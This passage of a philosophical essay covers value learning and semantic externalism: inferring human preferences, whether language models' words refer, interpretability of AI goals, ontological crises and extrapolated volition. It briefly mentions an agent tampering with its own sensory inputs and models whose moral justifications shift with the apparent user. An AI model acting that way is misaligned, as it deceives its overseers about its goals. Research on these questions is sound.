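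A commenter objected that the right way to separate preferences from how people pursue them may also be the most useful. When two hockey teams change ends for the second period, every player starts skating the other way, which is much easier to describe if we separate what each team wants from how it tries to get it. Armstrong accepted that this might make preferences easy to find, and thought the question needed empirical research. The hockey example makes the degenerate explanations look less attractive, but it doesn't help with reversed signs, because we could describe the change of ends just as briefly by saying that both teams are trying to lose and failing.

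People nevertheless read each other's values fairly well, and often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, but the agreement is only partial. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people disagree about what is rational in some choices between gambles. So a learner would have to get its assumptions from outside the behaviour it is studying, and it might matter whose assumptions they were. This doesn't make Ilse's values depend on other people, since she may want a clean river whatever anyone assumes about her.

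### Inferring one value from another

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx is more optimistic. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) begins with the problem that people care about far more than their behaviour shows. Most people would hate to find a scorpion in their bedroom, but few have had the chance to show it. The most important cases are new technologies and unprecedented disasters, for which there are no earlier reactions to learn from.

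Yet people make predictions like this all the time. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because the cousin presumably values being healthy and unhurt. On this view, values have a rational structure because people want many things as a means to other things they want. If we know some of a person's values and how they think the world works, we can work out many of their other values.

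In the paper's formula, the value V of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

The impact of o on another outcome x is the expected value, as far as x is concerned, if o happens, minus the expected value if it doesn't. In the paper's example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and no flu is worth 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 10 per cent with the vaccine and 30 per cent without. Then the impact of the vaccine is −10 − (−30) = 20. If she cares nothing for vaccination in itself, 20 is also its total value to her, though that value would be 0 if she were immune anyway.

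De Font-Reaulx argues that standard methods miss this because they represent a person's values with a single utility function, which can record that Miriam values being vaccinated but not why. A learner that watched her get the injection might conclude that she found being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It then couldn't infer that she would also welcome an equally protective nasal spray.

This is a good account of how a learner could avoid having to observe everything, but it doesn't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. Reversing the sign of every intrinsic value in the formula also reverses the sign of every impact, so a Miriam who longs for flu and always acts against her own interests has values with exactly the same structure. The method works only if we assume that people mostly try to get what they value and have some success. That normative assumption is very reasonable,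 but it doesn't follow from the structure.

The method is also better at finding means than ends. De Font-Reaulx uses "value" for anything a person wants, including vaccinations. The learner can sometimes reason backwards to what people care about for its own sake, as from Miriam's injection to her wish to stay well. But r(o) is a separate term that doesn't follow from anything else. Ilse, for example, cares about people she will never meet. If she does so because she cares about people in general, a learner that had discovered the general value could infer the particular one. But her choices might look just the same if she cared only about people she knew, and her concern for strangers isn't a means to anything the learner could check.

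The structure doesn't separate twins either, since each twin's values are related in the same way. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as a man's wish to smoke because he thinks it is harmless. Externalists would say that the AI has to look outside the head even to recognise some of these beliefs as false. Burge's patient, for example, is wrong about his thigh while his duplicate is right, though both hold their beliefs for the same reasons.

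### Food in whose stomach?

*Indexical values*, which people state relative to themselves, make it difficult for one agent to adopt another's values. Alice wants food in her stomach. If an AI copied this want unchanged, it would want food in its own stomach. To help Alice, it has to replace "my stomach" with "Alice's stomach". *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* raises the question of what would happen if AI systems copied indexical values, and suggests that the problem may be serious.

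The replacement is easy for stomachs but harder for other values. Suppose Alice wants her home to feel like hers. To satisfy this, an AI has to model what it is like for a place to feel like home to Alice, which depends on many details of her mind. It can't just find out which house she owns and furnish it to its own taste or the average taste. Much of what people find beautiful or funny depends on their minds in the same way.

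Ku's procedure includes a translation step for a related reason. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the procedure first expresses each person's values in that person's own concepts, then replaces those concepts with the things in the world they refer to before comparing people. Without this step, two brothers who each wanted "my share" of an inheritance to be the larger would seem to agree.

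Indexical values also make a scan insufficient if we assume only a little externalism. Even internalists accept that we couldn't tell whom to feed from a scan with no name attached.

### Do the missing facts come free?

Engineers could reply that none of this matters much in practice, because real value learners operate in the same world as the people they serve. A household robot can bring Oscar a glass of water without knowing any chemistry, because it fills the glass from his tap and whatever is in the tap is what he meant. Neighbours who learned their words in the same place constantly satisfy one another's wishes this way, without asking what fixes the content of a wish.

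This seems right about much ordinary help, and it suggests that designers can often ignore whether externalism is true. It doesn't show that externalism is false, since the robot succeeds by using the surroundings that externalists say matter.

Sharing a world with someone isn't always enough to learn what they want, though. Suppose one AI system serves both countries that use "vegetarian" differently. It has seen every menu in both, so it isn't missing any general facts. When a customer asks for a vegetarian dinner, it still has to find out where she learned the word, and her current address would be misleading if she had recently moved from one country to the other.

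Sharing a world with people also does not give a learner the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say it needs. People get their sense of what counts as a mistake partly from being human and growing up among humans, and a machine in the same surroundings may lack that background.

A learner who studies a person in isolation isn't given the facts about that person's surroundings and has to infer them. Suppose a hospital removes the name, address and medical history from a brain scan and sends the scan to a learner abroad. The learner would probably still do quite well, because there is no Twin Earth, and a brain full of memories of Lisbon almost certainly belongs to someone who has lived there. But it couldn't recover facts that left no trace in the brain. If a maternity ward had once sent two mothers home with each other's babies, and neither ever suspected, nothing in either woman's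 brain would reveal the swap. Yet each woman's wish that the child she gave birth to should be happy would be satisfied only if the child the other woman took home were happy.

A person's present circumstances can also mislead a learner that knows nothing else. The commenter who described the thermostat imagined a new superintelligence whose first human is *wireheaded*, meaning that a device directly stimulates the brain's pleasure centres. The superintelligence might conclude that humans value pleasurable brain states. If it first met humans in the environment they evolved in, it might conclude that they value nutritious food and healthy babies. The commenter said that the brains would be "basically the same". That is doubtful, since years of such stimulation would surely change a brain, and a wireheaded person might well remember caring about other things. The example is better evidence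 of how easily a learner could go wrong than of what determines a person's values.

Anyone simulating a person's brain would also have to simulate its surroundings, and could get them wrong. Even a household robot can rely on the tap to give Oscar what he wants only while it leaves the water supply alone. Once an AI can change what comes out of the tap, it has to learn whether Oscar wants the liquid he grew up with or whatever is there now.

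## Whether language models' words refer to what people value

A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, is further removed from the things people care about than a household robot is. If it learned from text alone, it has never seen anyone share anything fairly or unfairly. But people wrote the text, and their words already referred to things. If a community's use of "fairness" helps fix what the word refers to, a model that learns the word from the community's writing might refer to the same thing by it, much as Putnam could refer to elms after learning "elm" from people who can recognise them. In that case, if a customer asked the model for a fair way to divide an inheritance, its answer would be about fairness, even if the customer couldn't define the word.

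If reference requires perception or certain intentions, the word "fairness" in a model's output might have only the meaning that readers give it. Researchers disagree about this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Words with a history

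In a 1990 thought experiment, Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which each definition leads only to more Chinese characters (retold in Coelho Mollo and Millière, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, 2023). *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that today's models find patterns in how people describe the world but never connect those descriptions to the world.

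Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the text has a history, which may be enough for a model's words to refer. They imagine that Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano, although he knows nothing that would distinguish Peano from Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same words in sand would not have said anything about anyone, because they didn't get the name, as Luke did, from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same sentence has about as much information about Peano as Luke does, so its lack of experience can't be what stops its word from referring.

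The argument is easiest to accept for names. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, reports that Steffen Koch defends a version of it for proper names and certain related terms. It is less obvious what a chain of uses of "fairness" would lead back to, since nobody pointed at fairness and named it. But the argument doesn't depend on this, because if people's word "fairness" refers to something, a model that borrows the word could borrow that reference too. This holds whether causes, the word's role in reasoning or the best moral theory determines what it refers to.

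Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models borrow reference from human speakers. They think the central question is whether a model belongs to the *speech community*, the group of people whose shared use of a word connects it to its referent. They also allow that a model might belong to many communities at once, which could leave the reference of its words indeterminate. For example, a model trained on text from both of the countries that use "vegetarian" differently doesn't belong to either one in particular, so there may be no fact about whether its word rules out fish until a conversation makes clear whose usage is relevant.

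Models' outputs can also change how the community they learned from uses words, an effect that *Technohybridism* (2026) points out the debate has mostly ignored. If children learn "fair" partly from chatbots, then chatbots will have helped shape the usage that was supposed to give their own word "fair" its reference.

### Borrowing a word without meaning to

Kripke held that people who pick up a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye build the main objection on this point in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only if somebody produces them with suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

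The intention needn't be conscious. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes a flying animal is stuck there, her belief makes the sentence about an animal and not a piece of sports equipment. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require an implicit intention to use words as one's community does, of the sort a small child has. They leave open whether models have such an intention.

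Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that they don't:

- A model converts text into numerical codes, and "bat" gets the same code whichever kind of bat the writer meant.
- Training rewards only the prediction of these codes. The same type of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers indicates that they stand for words.
- If people had spoken a language with the same grammar and word patterns as English but wildly different meanings, training would probably have produced exactly the same model.

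The point about "bat" is weak. The initial code may be the same, but as Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, models then build representations that depend on the surrounding words, so they represent "bat" differently in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. An externalist can accept the point about the other language, because matching models could produce words that refer to different things, just as Oscar and his twin do.

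The aardvark example also doesn't fully support the objection. The pet's owner has decided to use the name for something else, and it is easy to see how that decision breaks the chain, but it doesn't follow that the chain breaks when nobody has decided anything. Mandelkern and Linzen's own example of Izzy, on the other side, is limited too. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by text on a screen, and most people would presumably still say that he has joined our speech community. But he sends messages like "Get me out of here!", and we may count him as a speaker because we assume he wants to get out.

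If models' outputs are meaningless, it is puzzling that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the text, and so give it an *ersatz meaning*. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think this gives ordinary users too little credit. In their view, meaning is "a low bar" that a chatbot's sentences can clear without the chatbot having a mind or any intentions. They point out that people who accuse a chatbot of inventing a quotation rely on its sentence having its usual meaning, since otherwise the sentence couldn't be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that an ersatz meaning is enough for the accusation. The choice between the two views makes little difference to someone who only wants to check the model's advice about the inheritance.

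Some philosophers defend models without appealing to history. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Piantadosi and Hill defend a conceptual role view, on which a model can learn much of a concept's meaning from text. They note that people don't perceive justice either. The view seems promising for "fair", which is closely connected to words like "deserve" and "share". But if Wedgwood is right that "ought" gets its meaning partly from its connection to planning, relations between words aren't enough to give it that meaning, and a system that only predicted text would lack the connection to planning.

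### Why a bank can't find the meaning of a credit score

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that looking only inside an AI system is the wrong way to find the content of its states. In their example, a bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network, which has about 150,000 connections, but nothing in it answers her question. With different training examples, the same program could have sorted people by their politics or their favourite films.

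Cappelen and Dever contrast SmartCredit with a short program that tests whether a number is prime by trying to divide it by every smaller number. That program's code explains why its output is about primes. They compare looking inside SmartCredit to examining a banknote's molecules to find out why it has value. A banknote has value because of what people do with it, and SmartCredit's output is about credit risk largely because of how people trained it and what they use it for. They add that SmartCredit's internal details can still be part of the explanation.

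They don't think existing externalist theories apply to AI systems unchanged, because philosophers designed those theories for humans. For example, one might say that a man's visual experience represents a snake because his ancestors survived by noticing snakes, but SmartCredit has no ancestors. We have to keep the general pattern of such explanations and drop the human details.

Cappelen and Dever adapt an idea from Timothy Williamson to decide which details to drop. Suppose Alex believes that faces reveal character, looks at Bea, and credits her with three qualities she lacks. A stranger in New Zealand has all three, but Alex's thought is still about Bea. Williamson explains this by saying that we should interpret people in the way that maximises what they know, and Alex knows that Bea is in front of him but knows nothing about the stranger. For AI systems, Cappelen and Dever would instead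 maximise what the *interpreters* come to know. This suits a credit score, which exists to inform a bank. It is less clearly right for a system with its own goals, because the most informative interpretation of its states may not match what it is pursuing.

The banknote comparison also has a limit. Molecules don't explain why money has value, but a close look at a note can reveal a forgery. Similarly, Lucie might want to know whether her sex lowered her score, and the bank can't answer that by describing the social role of credit scores. Rhee makes the related point that a chain of past uses may connect a language model's word to a thing, but it doesn't explain what inside the model lets this inherited reference guide its behaviour.

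### Six positions and some evidence

In a later version of their view, as Rhee summarises it, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model's internal states refer to things in the world if they carry information about those things and selection has given them the function of doing so, as in Millikan's theory. They think that training on human feedback, in which a model is adjusted according to people's ratings of its answers, can provide the right history of selection. On their view, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that externalist theories can also count against the claim that models' words have meaning, because many of these theories tie meaning to embodied action, taking part in social life, or inquiry that aims at the truth.

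Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the published views into five positions and defends a sixth. The positions differ on whether a model's words have *inferential* meaning, which is made up of their relations to other words, and on whether the words also refer to things.

| Position | Inferential meaning? | Reference? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure matches the world's |
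| 4 | Yes | Yes, because of chains of use outside the model |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots that have learned from human feedback |
| 6 (Søgaard's) | Yes | Yes, for both internal and external reasons |

The evidence for internal structure comes from comparing how models arrange words. A model represents words as points in a space, with related words close together. The arrangements for different languages are so alike that researchers have lined them up and extracted bilingual dictionaries without giving the computer any translations. The arrangements also resemble those in models trained on images, and the resemblance is closer in models that perform better. Søgaard argues that these results would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to one another.

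This is good evidence that models capture a lot of the world's structure. Søgaard claims only that it establishes *weak* reference, a match with other representations of the world rather than with the world itself. Weak reference doesn't solve the Twin Earth problem. A model trained on the twins' books would arrange "water", "rain" and "thirst" exactly as our models do, so the arrangement can't determine whether "water" refers to H₂O or XYZ.

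Søgaard has two main complaints about purely external accounts. The first is that they are too permissive, because a model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would still stand at the end of a chain of human uses. For the second, suppose one company adjusts a copy of a model to be non-sexist, another adjusts a second copy to be socialist, and the resulting models turn out identical. Søgaard asks whether the same output from the two models would now mean different things.

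An externalist who appeals to community use can say no, provided both companies' customers speak the same English. Saying no is harder for externalists who appeal to the system's own training. If a model was already so good that training on human feedback changed nothing, position 5 implies that the words of the "trained" copy refer and those of the original don't. Søgaard finds this absurd. People who accept Davidson's verdict on Swampman have already accepted something similar, but the result is more awkward here because engineers copy models all the time.

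### Reading goals out of a machine

People who want to know whether an AI system shares their values need to know more than what its words refer to. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers try to read off a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. Ideally, a "thought log" would list these attitudes over time. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, and then the goal of making that move.

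Chalmers recognises that externalism makes this difficult, because a complete record of a system's computations would have the same gap as a brain scan. He suggests three ways of dealing with this:

1. Researchers could include facts about the environment in the evidence they interpret. But it isn't obvious which facts to include, and some may be unknown.
2. They could log only narrow content.
3. They could use environmental facts where they have them and fairly narrow descriptions elsewhere, writing "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

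Chalmers thinks that narrow content may be enough for many purposes, and this seems right for predicting what a system will do. But suppose the log of a system that screens job applicants contains the goal "treat applicants in the way people around here call fair". In the notation of the hard-drive example, the log gives us t without E. To learn whether achieving the goal would give applicants what they value, we would have to know who "people around here" are for a system trained on text from many different places. The system's developers could at least have kept that text, whereas no one can keep a complete record of a person's childhood.

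### Familiar sentences, unfamiliar meanings

All of this assumes that our language can express what a system represents. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, asks whether AI systems might use languages that differ from ours in their basic structure. Human sentences typically name something and describe it. Eklund discusses a language that Agustín Rayo devised, whose symbols are all of one type and neither name nor describe anything. Together, the symbols pick out a set of possible situations, somewhat as coordinates pick out a place.

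Eklund's argument that this might apply to AI is openly speculative. Some linguists, following Chomsky, think that humans learn language using inborn structures specific to language. Language models learn with general-purpose methods, so their sentences might look like English but lack its underlying structure. Eklund raises several doubts about this argument and allows that the most reasonable view may be that the models' sentences mean just what ours do. The possibility seems more serious for a language that AI systems developed among themselves.

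A less exotic but more worrying possibility for human values is that a model might apply "fair" exactly as people do in every case they have written about, and quite differently in cases that nobody has considered. Its word would then be like "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented to apply to green things observed before a certain future date and to blue things otherwise. Eklund doesn't count a language with such words as alien, because "grue" is still an ordinary predicate. Mandelkern and Linzen could say that the model's word still refers to fairness and that the model gets the new cases wrong, just as Luke is wrong about Peano. Others would say that the word never referred to fairness. On both views, anyone who followed the model's advice in a new case would be equally badly served.

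### Referring to fairness without being moved by it

In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one of them "stunning" without having retrieved the text. Stone and Stojnić think the reply was flawed because the word had its ordinary meaning. People normally use "stunning" to express their own response to something they have read, and ChatGPT had not read the essay.

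Similarly, a speaker can refer to a value without holding it. A swindler's word "honest" refers to honesty, and the swindle wouldn't work otherwise. Chalmers stresses that a system can represent an outcome without having it as a goal. If researchers find that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, they can't yet tell whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when they know the whole proposition, the system could have it as a goal, believe it, or only be supposing it.

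Existing methods are better at finding beliefs than goals. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a simpler program to read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different board, the network made moves that suited the new board. Doing the same for goals would require examples of systems whose goals were already known. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on morality. Researchers can decode basic moral categories from models' internal activity, but studies have found models whose judgements of particular cases don't fit the principles they endorse, or whose moral justifications change depending on who the user appears to be.

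Suppose a model's word "fair" refers to exactly what the customer's does. The customer can then treat the model's advice about the inheritance as advice about fairness, and check whether the advice is true. If one of the heirs uses the same model to negotiate, its word will still refer to fairness, but that gives the other heirs no assurance that fairness makes any difference to what the model does.

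## Carrying a person's values into a new environment

Even an AI system that gives weight to friendship and knows where its users come from has to decide what counts as friendship in circumstances they had not encountered when they learned the word. Ruth is seventy-five and cares about friendship for its own sake. In the town where she grew up, people used "friend" only for other people. For some years she has lived in a city where many residents have artificial companions, programs that chat with them, remember last year's conversations and detect when they sound unwell. The residents sincerely call these companions their friends. Ruth asks an AI assistant to arrange her life to include as much friendship as possible.

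The assistant has two plans. Under plan A, Ruth gets an excellent companion that is always available, but she rarely sees other people. Under plan B, she shares a house with two old friends who are sometimes busy or cross. In the notation of the hard-drive example, the assistant can score the plans by t(home)(new), which judges life in the city by the content that Ruth's home town gave her value. Or it can use t(new)(new), which judges that life by the content her value would have if the city had supplied it instead.

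| | Home content, t(home)(new) | New content, t(new)(new) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: the companion | 2 | 10 |
| Plan B: the shared house | 7 | 7 |

Let p be the assistant's degree of confidence that the new content is the right one to use. Plan A has an expected score of 2(1 − p) + 10p = 2 + 8p, and plan B scores 7 whatever p is. So an assistant that maximises the expected score picks plan A only if p is greater than 5/8.

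Internalists and externalists can both favour the second column. An internalist takes it to be v, the fixed function that judges each world by the standard found there. An externalist might favour it because they think slow switching has replaced Ruth's old concept with her neighbours'.

The two columns differ only if Ruth's surroundings help determine what she means. Chalmers lists "friend" among the words whose core uses don't depend on the speaker's surroundings. If Ruth's own idea of a friend settles whether a program could be one, the columns are the same, and the assistant only has to learn that idea. The columns can differ if she defers to the people around her on part of the question, or if the nature of her first friends fixes what she means by "friend", as the liquid in the lakes fixes what Oscar means by "water".

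### Where a credence could come from

Part of p concerns whether the content of Ruth's value has changed, which is a matter of fact. The assistant could ask how long she has lived in the city, whom she talks to, and whether she calls her neighbours' companions their friends. If she lets her neighbours correct her use of "friend", as Burge's patient let his doctor correct him, she is probably deferring to them.

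The rest of p concerns which content the assistant should serve if the old and new contents differ. Ruth made her request this week, but she has valued friendship for seventy years, and the assistant can't learn which of these matters more from any fact about the city. Suppose it is 80 per cent confident that the content has changed, and 70 per cent confident that, if so, it should go by the new content. Then p is 0.56, and plan B beats plan A by 7 to 6.48. If the assistant were instead 90 per cent confident that the content had changed, p would be 0.63 and plan A would win by 7.04 to 7. The choice of how Ruth spends her old age would therefore depend on small differences between numbers that nobody knows how to estimate.

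The calculation also assumes that a point in one column is worth as much as a point in the other. A utility function gives the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, but its unit is arbitrary, like the size of a degree on a thermometer. If we double every score in the second column, the ranking under the new content stays the same, but the threshold for p falls from 5/8 to 5/11. In general, if one point of new content is worth k points of home content, the threshold is 5/(5 + 3k).

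We could set the exchange rate using outcomes on which the two contents agree. For example, we might score complete solitude 0 and the shared house 7 under both, which gives them the same unit. This seems reasonable for Ruth, because the contents differ only about companions. But we could instead score solitude 0 and the best available plan 10 in each column, which would raise the threshold to about 0.70. Nothing about Ruth obviously favours either method.

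A more cautious assistant could choose the plan whose worst score is highest. It would pick plan B without needing p, though it would still have to compare the columns. But the same rule would also pick plan B if B scored only 2.1 in both columns, giving up a large possible gain to avoid a tiny possible loss.

### The old standard or the new one

The simplest argument for home content is that it is what Ruth cared about when she formed the value. If she had foreseen the move, she might have asked someone to make sure she always had friends, and she would have meant people. As with the wiped hard drive, home content is also harder to satisfy with little effort, since a housing department wouldn't make its tenants less lonely by getting everyone to call the lifts their friends.

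But home usage may have been narrow only because no other cases had come up. Someone who grew up before sound recording might have used "music" only for what players perform in the room. It would be strange for an assistant to refuse that person a record player just to stick to the old usage. And if slow switching has already happened, an assistant that acts on the home content gives Ruth something she no longer wants.

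Home content can preserve mistakes too. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines the Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks interracial marriages would have disgusted even most abolitionists, and he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. His example is mainly about people's moral views, not the meanings of their words. But if a prejudice had become part of what people meant by "marriage", an assistant that always used home content would enforce it.

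The essay *Ethics is not geometry* counts an animal's surroundings as part of its values, because evolution can produce useful behavior either by putting knowledge in the animal's brain or by relying on regular features of its surroundings. For example, a moth may fly straight by keeping the moon at a constant angle, which would make it circle a lamp. We can't say whether the moth believes that the lamp is the moon or just prefers to fly that way around lights. On this view, a value consists of knowledge, ways of reasoning and an environment, and extrapolating it to another environment "gives an error message".

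This claim seems too strong, because it would mean that Ruth lost her old values every time she moved house. The essay is more convincing about cases where two descriptions of a value always applied to the same things in the person's original environment. In Ruth's youth, only humans could understand her and be kind to her, so nothing distinguished wanting human friends from wanting friends who understood her and were kind.

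### Later use and earlier meaning

Perhaps what happens later can settle what Ruth wanted. *Temporal externalism* is the view that what people mean now depends partly on how they or their community will use their words in the future. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, defends it with the example of Edwin, who lives on an island where birds are the only things that fly. His people have a word, "ave", and believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. If Edwin first sees a plane in the air, he calls it an ave, and when it lands he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he first sees a plane on the ground, he says that it isn't an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that not only aves can fly. In both cases he thinks he is using the word as he always has, and Jackman thinks he is right, because Edwin's later use settles whether "ave" had meant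 "flying thing" or "bird" all along.

Jackman also gives a real example, the name "Grant's zebra", which naturalists introduced around 1820 for a type of zebra from Kenya. A few years later they named another type from what is now Zimbabwe, and only afterwards discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species.

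Jackman argues that what someone meant in 1820 can depend on events in 1823, because the dependence isn't causal. A claim made in 1995 that Clinton would win re-election in 1996 was true because of what happened in 1996, but the election caused nothing in 1995. He also argues that people who accept Kripke's and Burge's examples already let past use and other speakers' use affect what someone means, so they need a reason to exclude future use.

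Not every later change in a word's use affects what earlier speakers meant. English speakers once used "girl" for boys as well, and our present use doesn't show that they were making a mistake. Jackman therefore requires the later use to be an *accessible equilibrium*, a consistent way of using the word that keeps enough of what speakers already firmly believed, with no rival keeping significantly more. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman adds that the change must be epistemically motivated, which roughly means that people make it because they have reasons to think it correct rather than because it is useful to them.

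If temporal externalism is true, the assistant has a third option. It can judge the plans by Ruth's home content as later use has settled it. Suppose people learn what companions are like, argue about what friendship requires, and conclude that some companions are friends. If home usage had left the question open, this could settle that Ruth's value had covered companions all along, and plan A would score 10 by her home content too. The change would not count if people began using "friend" differently because manufacturers advertised their products as friends. If the community split into two groups with incompatible uses, Jackman would say that the word had never definitely included or excluded companions.

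Retractions could matter too. According to *Relativism, metasemantics, and the future* (2020), later behaviour such as taking back an assertion helps determine what the assertion meant. If Ruth spent a year with a companion and then withdrew her remark that no machine could be her friend, the withdrawal would help make the original remark false. This is worrying if the company that makes the companion designed it to win people over.

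### Discovering a value or making one

When the assistant works out what Ruth's value implies for life in the city, it might be discovering something that was already true of her or deciding something that was not yet true. It is a discovery if her home town had already settled what "friend" means. Temporal externalism complicates this answer, because Jackman distinguishes between what a word means and whether its meaning is settled. A word's meaning is settled only if every possible future gives it the same meaning. If the future was open in 1820, "Grant's zebra" already referred to the Kenyan zebras, but this was not yet settled.

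An assistant that only predicted how people would come to use "friend" would be trying to discover what Ruth meant, but an assistant can also influence how they come to use it. It might first introduce Ruth to a companion as a kind voice on the telephone, or as a machine on a repair bench. This is like choosing whether Edwin first sees a plane in the air or on the ground, and it could settle the meaning of the word the assistant is supposed to interpret. Simulating several futures wouldn't avoid this, because only what people do in the actual future can settle what Ruth meant.

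On a rival account, "ave" at first referred partly to birds and partly to flying things. A sentence using the word was then true only if it was true on both interpretations, and Edwin's sentence "All aves lay eggs" was neither true nor false. The meaning of his word changed when he encountered planes. If "friend" works the same way, it is already true that plan B would give Ruth friendship, but there is no fact yet about whether the companion in plan A would. Extrapolating her value to companions would then mean creating part of that value.

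Jackman admits that there may be no conclusive reason to prefer his account to this one. In later work, he argues that people who treat meaning as definite may be making what he calls a practical commitment that guides how they use words, rather than only describing a fact about those words. If so, saying that Ruth always meant one thing is partly a decision to hold her and her successors to a shared standard, and an assistant has no obvious right to make that decision for them.

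### When the thing a person values does not exist

A person's understanding of the world can change even if the world doesn't. The *ontology* of an agent's model of the world is the set of things and states the model contains. An agent that replaces its ontology may find that its goals no longer apply to anything, a problem that de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls an ontological crisis. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms.

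One way to avoid such crises is to give the agent goals about its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about what happens in the world, and an agent might tamper with its inputs. The paper proposes translating the old goal instead. Suppose a utility function U gives a score to each state in the old model, O₀. We look for a map, φ, from states of the new model, O₁, to states of the old one. The translated utility function is then

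U(φ(state in O₁))

The map φ can assign one new state to several old states with different probabilities. De Blanc chooses φ and a second map, from old states to new ones, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the prediction back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations.

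De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wanted to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thought the corridor had four squares, but it had five. In the best of ten runs, the method matched the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one and split the new middle square almost equally between the two old inner squares. The translated goal gave a score of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other square, which seems correct.

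The paper describes its method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. A harder problem is that the method looks for a match even when the thing the agent valued doesn't exist. Suppose villagers want to please a river spirit, believing that the river floods whenever the spirit is angry. They then learn that melting snow causes the floods. A map that preserves their predictions would match "the spirit is pleased" with "the river is calm", and an AI that used it might build a dam. That would suit villagers who had only wanted to keep their houses dry, but for those who had wanted to show gratitude to someone, the map would produce a goal they never had.

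LessWrong, a discussion site, describes the human version in its entry on *ontological crisis*. It says that people whose view of the world has collapsed go through a deep crisis and have to reconstruct their preferences to fit their new view. Reconstructing preferences sounds more like making values than translating them.

De Blanc's map also depends only on the agent's two models, so it would translate the goals of Oscar and his twin in the same way.

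### Where the idealised person lives

In his essay, Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), roughly what people would agree on wanting if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. He meant this only as a starting procedure, which could be replaced with something better if people would want that under the same conditions. He also warned that he might abandon the idea by the following year.

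In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A doesn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Only his knowledge of the facts has to change, and what he means by "diamond" can stay the same.

Yudkowsky describes an idealised version of someone as the result of giving them new knowledge, letting them think for a year, and seeing what they would believe after growing up for fifty years. Growing up is different because fifty years is plenty of time for slow switching, so it matters where the imagined person spends those years. Yudkowsky rules out a person who makes every decision "alone in a padded cell", because real people influence one another and some of that influence makes them kinder. He also allows people's extrapolated wishes to exclude influences they would reject, such as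 the most appealing trashy television. The imagined surroundings therefore contain other people, but it is unclear whether they also contain artificial companions or the AI itself.

Suppose the AI imagines Ruth spending fifty more years in a city full of companions, and this older Ruth recommends as much friendship as possible. That is the same request the AI started with, but the older Ruth may mean something else by "friendship". The AI could avoid the word by asking her to choose between plan A and plan B for her former self. But her choice would still depend on what she counts as friendship, which she might have learned in the imagined city. If the AI imagined her back in her home town instead, she might choose differently.

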